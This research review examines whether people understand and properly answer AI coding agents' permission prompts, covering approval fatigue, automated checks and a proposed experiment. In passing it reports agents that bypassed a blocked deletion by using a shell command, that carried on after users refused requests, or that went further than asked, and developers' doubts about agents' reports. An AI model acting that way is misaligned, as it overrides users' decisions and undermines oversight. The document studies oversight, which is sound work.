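People took 230 seconds on average to spot a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, though the interval for this difference includes zero. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one. The paper's averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display.

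However, participants were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new display, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64 with the old one. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero, and each average comes from only 11 judgements. The likely cause is the checklist, which the researchers filled in from the agent's own record. When the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick next to it. One participant accepted results because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

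An earlier test of three summary designs supports the same conclusion. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist, although the tasks differed between designs. Those who missed an error often said the process looked reasonable.

In Hossain's study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their results better with each fuller prompt. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, fell from 0.210 to 0.143, where zero is perfect. But every summary was true. Hossain and colleagues warn that people might trust a confident but false summary, and propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false ones. Experience alone may not correct misplaced confidence. In Dissanayake's study, programmers were about as confident in work with hidden errors after seeing the results of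 their first three tasks as they had been before.

### When bad requests are rare

Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses, and they describe the results as exploratory. Their volunteers were reviewing requests in invented scenarios and had no task of their own to finish, so they lost nothing by refusing, whereas Yan's participants were trying to get to an airport. Volunteers who give up 20 minutes without pay may also be more careful than most people.

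The mix of requests probably matters more. Half of them were bad, so participants had good reason to look for problems in every request. People miss rare targets far more often than common ones. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this happens even to trained radiologists and airport security staff. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect fewer targets when 2% of cases contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms, because they become less willing to report a target.

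The same shift could undo much of the benefit of a better prompt. Suppose only ten of an agent's next 1,000 requests are bad, and a user with the linked summary refuses requests at the rates in the study. The user would refuse about eight of the bad requests and about 140 legitimate ones, so about 19 out of 20 refusals would be mistakes. Few people would put up with that for long. If the user became readier to approve until they refused only 1% of legitimate requests, without getting better at telling good requests from bad, they would approve about 71% of the bad ones, compared with the 55% that volunteers approved with the short description.

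## Software developers approving the actions of coding agents

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write and test programs on the developer's own computer. They can ask for approval dozens of times during one task, and most of the requests are probably harmless, so bad ones are easy to miss. But developers know far more than most people about what a command can do to their files. If understanding were enough to make people choose carefully, developers should answer these prompts carefully.

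### What developers said they understood

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115. About 70% of the survey respondents had worked in IT for at least six years. Among respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% said they partly understood, and one person reported no understanding.

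The interviewees were less sure, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The interviewees were most confident about what they could see, such as changed files, logs and finished code. One said they understood the output and "only observable things". Others did not know how an agent decided when to request permission, or what happened to their data.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked. Survey respondents only had to tick a box, while interviewees had to explain themselves. In Rozenblit and Keil's study, having to explain lowered people's ratings of their own understanding.

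In the same survey, 62.6% of the 115 respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 people must have had this doubt while also claiming full understanding. The two answers can be consistent, since a developer may know how an agent works and have learned not to trust its reports. But a developer with this doubt cannot always know what the agent has done, however well they understand the technology.

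Developers mostly learn what an agent did by checking afterwards, with 73.9% reviewing its changes and 67.0% looking at its reasoning or logs. This works for mistakes in code, which they can still correct. But they have to answer an approval prompt before the agent acts, and one interviewee approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

### Rules for allowing and refusing

The 107 respondents who had noticed permission requests, or were unsure whether they had, also described how they decide. The table shows the most common answers.

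| Request or circumstances | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will only read | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| The agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| The access has clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| The agent wants to delete files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| The request does not fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
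| Sensitive data | Would never allow | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never allow | 58.9% |
| Full administrator access to the computer | Would never allow | 56.1% |
| The agent wants to delete files | Would never allow | 23.4% |

Like phone users, many of these developers judged a request by whether it suited the task. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. One was wary of deletions and preferred to do them personally. This developer also relied on backups and on Git, which keeps earlier versions of files.

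These are sensible rules, and people can follow them without knowing how an agent works. But they need to know what approving a request will lead to, since even reading a file can do harm if the agent later sends the contents somewhere.

People's settings may also allow actions they say they would refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed everything run through a program such as Python, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Anthropic treats the two kinds of rule as practically equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything, including deleting files. A developer who would "never" let an agent delete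 files may therefore have already allowed it. Nobody asked the people who wrote these rules whether they knew how much the rules allowed.

Salerno and colleagues cannot show whether developers who understood their agents made better choices, because they asked people to rate their own understanding and did not test it. They also published only totals, so readers cannot tell whether the 84 people who claimed full understanding answered the permission questions differently from the other 31.

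The choices were also self-reported, and some answers were hard to reconcile. While 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. At least 24 people must have said they paid close attention without saying they read the requests carefully.

### Knowing the risks and approving anyway

A larger survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), did compare what developers knew with how they said they behaved. The 203 developers reported how often they approved seven kinds of action without looking closely, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets. In total, 64% said they often did this for at least one kind.

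Developers who knew more about the risks reported reviewing agents' actions less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Their odds of doing so were about three times as high, and 2.8 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

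This doesn't mean that knowledge makes developers careless. Hearing about an incident is different from understanding a particular prompt, which the survey did not test. Developers who know agents well may approve quickly because they watch the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, as 57% said they did. The link could also arise because some people tick more answers of every kind. It remained after excluding those who gave identical answers for all seven actions, but that removes only the most obvious cases. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the dangers is enough to make people read prompts.

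Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not reliably more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were more careful about four kinds of action, including destructive commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

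### Habit and deadlines

Habituation is the main alternative to understanding as a predictor of approval. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), a study that long predates AI agents, Böhme and Köpsell tested this by showing 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent.

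Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept anything similar. They used response times and visits to the online help to distinguish people who had thought about the request from those who had answered automatically. Their finding implies that people can respond to a new prompt out of habit, so developers may approve even a new agent's first request automatically because it looks like hundreds of others.

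In Salerno's survey, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee was quite concerned at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar things. Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

Deadlines had a similar effect. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result and release it if it worked. These people understood commands as well as they had when they were more careful, so their understanding cannot explain why they stopped reading.

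People who review agents' code also become more likely to approve it over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to software projects on GitHub. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

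Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of declining scrutiny. But reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they object, so more approvals would lead to fewer comments even if scrutiny hadn't declined. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may also have improved during those months, in which case the reviewers were right to approve more.

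The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share grows with experience. The increase could again reflect fatigue, well-founded trust or both.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This is the figure people cite most often for approval fatigue. By August, Anthropic put the rate at 97% and said that such a high rate suggested many people were clicking by reflex.

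The approval rate alone cannot show this. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of which would do damage, and each approves 97%. The first refuses exactly the 30 damaging requests. The second refuses 30 at random without reading any, and so on average approves about 29 of the damaging ones. If only ten requests in 1,000 were damaging, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

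Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This shows they are willing to say no, but they reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach. They have much less to disagree with in a request to list the files in a folder.

Researchers have to include requests that a careful reader would refuse to find out whether people read approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 software testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check in Claude's Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

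Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People don't forget what commands do within a session, so the decline fits fatigue better than misunderstanding. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue from the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may have failed to recognise the danger.

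The testers may also not have cared. They were working in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so even someone who understood the command had little reason to stop it. Anthropic does not report asking them what they thought the command would do. It published the result to support making the automated check the default. An independent repetition with people working on their own projects would be more convincing.

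### Prompts that showed the command and hid its effect

Even a rested and knowledgeable developer may be unable to judge a request from what is on the screen. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, mostly from GitHub, of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" is command-line shorthand for that folder.

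The researchers identified the user's review, or lack of it, as a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. The uninformative prompts showed a command but not which files it would affect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, so a developer who understands the command still can't tell what it will do without opening the file.

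Standing rules, which approve future actions too, make this harder. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it asked for approval to run a long line of code. One option was to approve it and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that can change any file the user can edit. Someone thinking about the one-word change could easily give Codex permission to change other files without asking.

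These counts do not show how much more dangerous automatic approval is. People are unlikely to report the times when nothing went wrong, and the reports do not include how often each user approved actions by hand. Automatic approval appears in 28% of the reports, but Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. If that were typical of all the agents in the reports, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of them even if it added no danger. The 31 uninformative prompts are better evidence for the narrower point that understanding a command is sometimes not enough.

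Refusing a request may not prevent the action either. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not delete a file with their built-in tool and used a shell command instead. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Codex may have found a permitted way to do the work, but a developer who wanted to forbid the work altogether could not convey that by refusing one command.

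### What fewer prompts would do

Wang and colleagues argue that every common way to reduce fatigue by asking users less often gives up some protection. Approving each action protects users well in principle but demands the most attention. "Always allow" saves effort but steadily widens what the agent may do, and few products help users narrow it again. Limits on folders or websites fall between these two, but people set them before they know what the task will need.

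How well approving each action protects developers depends on whether they read the prompts. If they behave anything like Anthropic's testers, the protection is much weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited supply, and prompts about routine actions use it up, leaving less for dangerous ones. A system that requires approval for 500 actions a day may therefore be less safe than one that requires it for five.

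*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ran a simulation that assumed each prompt in a session made the next approval more likely. In that simulation, showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones concerned the actions that mattered.

Whether an automated check helps depends on how carefully the user already reviews prompts. As a rough calculation, suppose the check silently lets through 17% of harmful actions and sends the other 83% to the user. The 17% is Anthropic's figure for its own check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of harmful requests when every action triggered a prompt. A user like them would do better with the check if they caught more than 16.4% of the harmful actions they still saw (13.6 ÷ 0.83), which seems achievable with far fewer prompts to read. But a user who already catches 90% would do worse,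 because they would see only 83% of harmful actions. Anthropic similarly calls its check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and advises them to keep reviewing changes to important systems.

Wang and colleagues want software to screen out clearly safe actions and leave the uncertain ones to people, because only users know what they want. The errors made by Anthropic's check support this view. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

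Anthropic nevertheless made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way and sometimes asks the user.

Another way to cut prompts is to let the agent act and make its actions easy to reverse. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents detected and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. Nobody can take back a leaked password, so YoloFS still prompts the user before an agent opens certain files.

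With this design, developers can see which files a command has changed, so they don't have to predict what it will do. That suits people who learn about agents mainly from their results, but they would still have to read the list of changes at the end of a long session.

People who see fewer prompts also have fewer chances to learn what their agent is doing. One of Salerno's interviewees found the individual permission messages easy to understand but, after bypassing them, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

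## How to test the link directly for agent prompts

Sixteen searches of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and one general web search found no 2026 study that tested people's understanding of an agent's prompt, recorded the same people's decisions on it and reported whether the two were linked. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover PubMed, news outlets or publishers' sites.

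Several studies came close to testing this link directly. Hossain and colleagues measured both understanding and decisions but published only the averages for each prompt. Yan recorded decisions but had people rate their own understanding. Li, Khabra and colleagues logged every decision in their test of narrower permissions but had only 16 participants. Wu and colleagues have released their data on what people would let an agent share. Flemings and Annavaram, who reused the data, list measures of trust in AI, privacy concerns and familiarity with AI tools, but no comprehension score.

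### Two experiments with useful flaws

Ma and colleagues compared understanding and choice in the same people, but for a privacy policy rather than an agent prompt. Among parents who could consent whatever their quiz score, 96.9% of those who passed the quiz did so, compared with 97.3% of those who failed. The published counts imply that 31 of the 32 parents who passed consented, as did 107 of the 110 who failed.

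The experiment had only four refusals, so it could easily have missed a real link. Parents also saw the correct answers after the quiz and apparently before they decided, so those who failed could learn what they had missed. And every parent saw the same policy, so the experiment could not show whether a parent would accept a harmless version and refuse a harmful one.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) varied what 48 people understood about an AI writing assistant by randomly assigning them to watch either a video on how to use it or a longer one that also explained how it worked. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant, which was designed to put a language error into two of every five suggestions.

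People who watched the longer video correctly answered more questions about how the assistant worked, but they also accepted more of the faulty suggestions and their letters contained more errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much.

This is weak evidence against the idea that better understanding always improves choices. The longer video lasted almost nine minutes and the other about four, so boredom may have played a part. Of the people who watched the longer video, 42% were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing how a language model produces suggestions is also little help in spotting a grammatical error, whereas knowing what "Allow" covers is directly relevant to deciding whether to press it.

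### A test that could fail

Researchers could give people a simulated mailbox and ask them to plan a trip with an AI assistant. Each participant would first choose some limits, such as letting the assistant read their mail only for this trip. An approval would count as unsafe if it broke one of the participant's own limits.

Participants then see a permission prompt with inactive buttons and answer four questions about what would happen if they pressed "Allow":

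- Which data could the assistant reach?
- What could it do with the data?
- How long would its access last?
- Could they undo the permission, and could they undo anything the assistant had already done?

The last question has two parts because disconnecting an account does not bring back an email. Researchers should mark the answers against what the software does, since prompts can be wrong. They should also score each question separately, because overestimating and underestimating an assistant's access could affect choices in opposite ways.

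A small pilot would show which error is most common. Misjudging how long access lasts is a plausible candidate. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a class on "skills", add-ons that keep instructing an agent until the user removes them. Students tended to check a skill's code and needed guidance to consider what they were authorising. The worksheet asked what would change if they sent the same instructions once, as an ordinary message. A similar question would work well in the pilot.

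Suppose the pilot finds that many people think "Allow" lasts only until the task ends. The researchers could then write six bad requests that would be acceptable if this were true. For example, the assistant might ask to read the user's bank emails to check one payment, with an "Allow" button that keeps the access open for months. Six good requests would resemble the bad ones but offer "Allow once". Only someone who knows that "Allow" outlasts the task could tell the good requests from the bad ones.

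Two more requests should be bad for an unrelated reason, such as a request to send a passport scan to a stranger. A mistaken belief about how long access lasts should affect decisions only on the first six bad requests, while general carefulness should affect all eight. This would help separate the effects of belief and carefulness, which was a problem in the Signal survey because people who could explain the PIN were also more likely to use a password manager.

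Decisions on good requests matter because people can become more or less willing to approve requests without their overall accuracy changing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two kinds of AI advice and found that accuracy was similar with both, but that people given direct recommendations needed less evidence before deciding.

Researchers should also measure three other things that could affect both understanding and choice:

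- **Technical skill.** A short test would be better than a job title, and researchers should not assume that skill helps. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. People with postgraduate degrees noticed the attacks 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for people with less education.
- **Trust in the agent.** In the same study, people who trusted the agent less during the task noticed more attacks (23.2% compared with 7.0%). But noticing an attack could itself reduce trust, so researchers should measure trust before the first request.
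- **Prior exposure.** Yu and colleagues found that approvals of agents' code rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of reviewers' records. The rise followed the number of reviews people had done more than the date. Participants could report how many agent prompts they usually answer, or share logs if they have them.

After answering the four questions, a random half of the participants read a short correction of the most common error. The other half read a neutral text of the same length, perhaps about the screen layout. Everyone then responds to the requests and finally answers the four questions again, to show whether the correction taught them anything.

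### What would count for and against each claim

Researchers should fix the thresholds before collecting data. The ones below are examples.

| Claim | Supporting result | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding is common | At least a third of people get the length of access wrong | Fewer than one in ten get it wrong |
| People who misunderstand make worse choices | Among people who read the neutral text, those with the mistaken belief approve more of the six bad requests than others with similar skill, trust and exposure | The two kinds of people approve bad requests at about the same rate, and the margin of error rules out a 15-point difference |
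| Correcting the misunderstanding improves choices | People who read the correction approve fewer bad requests and about as many good ones | The correction changes what people believe, but the margin of error rules out a 15-point fall in unsafe approvals |

If the correction doesn't change what people believe, the experiment provides little evidence for or against the third claim. That happened with Chrome's redesigned warning, whose new text barely improved comprehension.

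### Two traps

Asking people about a prompt may make them more careful with it. *OAuthHub* first checked whether people understood a request and then asked how likely they were to grant it. For each of the three apps, more than 40% leaned towards refusing the ordinary request, but some might have been less wary if nobody had just asked them what it meant.

The remedy is to add a group that reads the neutral text and answers the four questions only after making its choices. If this group approves more bad requests than people who answered first, answering the questions made people more careful. This group's answers are a less reliable measure of what people believed when they chose, because they may have learned from the requests or adjusted their answers to justify their choices. But if beliefs predict choices in both groups, asking the questions first is unlikely to be the reason.

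The other problem is that a correction may work only as a warning. People who learn that access lasts for months may become nervous and refuse more of everything. Warnings alone can have a large effect. In the study by Li, Dai and colleagues, 25.0% of people who received alerts that interrupted their work noticed a risk, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only a static notice.

To separate teaching from alarm, another group should read a warning that is as long as the correction but explains nothing. These two texts have 16 words each:

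- **Correction:** "Allowing mail access lets the assistant read your mail after this task, until you disconnect it."
- **Warning:** "Assistants can make serious mistakes, so please think carefully about every request before you allow it."

If the correction and the warning reduce unsafe approvals equally, the correction probably worked as a warning. If the correction taught people something useful, those who read it should refuse more of the six bad requests than those who read the warning, without refusing more good ones.

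Hossain's results suggest that if people with the short prompt became more willing to refuse requests but no better at telling bad ones from legitimate ones, they would have to refuse about 16% of the legitimate requests to refuse 60% of the bad ones. That is roughly twice the share of legitimate requests they actually refused.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in unsafe approvals from 55%, the rate with Hossain's short prompt, to 40%. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a fall of this size. If every decision came from a different person, the number of decisions in each group would be:

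(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.55 − 0.40)² = 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance at the two approval rates. The last term is the difference we want to detect. Because it is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

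But each participant answers six bad requests, and answers from the same person tend to be alike. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.3. At an approval rate of 55%, someone who had approved one bad request would then approve another 68.5% of the time, compared with 38.5% for someone who had refused it. Six such answers contain less information than six answers from different people, so the researchers multiply the total by a correction called the design effect:

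1 + (6 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.5

They therefore need 170 × 2.5 = 425 decisions per group. At six decisions per person, each group needs 71 people. Comparing the correction with the neutral text takes 142 people, and the two extra groups bring the total to 284.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. Each group would need 43 people if it were 0.1, and 100 if it were 0.5. Giving each person 12 bad requests instead of six helps little, because a group would still need 61 people, and the extra requests might lead them to start approving out of habit.

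Seventy-one people per group is a minimum, because some of the other comparisons are harder:

| Comparison | Rates to tell apart | Independent decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and neutral text | 55% and 40% of bad requests approved | 170 | 71 |
| Correction and a warning that achieves half the fall | 47.5% and 40% of bad requests approved | About 680 | 285 |
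| Extra caution and no extra caution | 16% and 8% of good requests refused | About 300 | About 125 |

Testing the second claim also requires more people, because it means comparing those who misread the prompt with those who understood it within the group that read the neutral text. That group needs about 142 people to detect a 15-point difference if half of them misread the prompt, and about 220 if 80% do, because so few would have understood it.

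The calculation also doesn't allow for differences between requests. If everyone answers the same six bad requests, the result may depend on those six, so the researchers should draw each person's requests from a larger pool. Hossain and colleagues allowed for these differences in their analysis.

Small pilots are also a poor basis for these numbers. Rismani and colleagues planned their experiment around a pilot with eight people, in which those who watched the longer video accepted faulty suggestions half as often. In the full experiment, the difference went in the opposite direction. The 55% rate comes from 20 volunteers, so it could also be far from the true rate.

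### Why a field study needs far more

In the simulated mailbox, 71 people answering 14 requests each would see fewer than 1,000 prompts. A test in everyday use would take many more, because only decisions on bad requests count towards the unsafe approval rate, and perhaps one request in 100 is bad. If each person answered 100 prompts and exactly one was bad, the researchers would not need to correct for repeated answers, but they would need 170 people and 17,000 prompts per group to get 170 decisions on bad requests. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, they would need 170,000 prompts per group.

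The effect may also be smaller. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands that the company planted among ordinary prompts. To detect a fall from 86% to 81%, a study would need about 860 decisions on bad requests in each group, or 86,000 prompts per group if one in 100 is bad.

Researchers would also need to find out which real requests broke the user's wishes, often by asking people about actions they no longer remember. They could plant harmless imitations of bad requests, as Anthropic did, but planting many would make bad requests common again and might put people on their guard. Hossain and colleagues suggest varying how rare bad requests are. For example, half the participants could see one bad request in two and the others one in 20. Each person in the second group would have to answer 120 prompts to see six bad ones. This is feasible over several days and would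 show whether a correction still helps once people are used to pressing "Allow".
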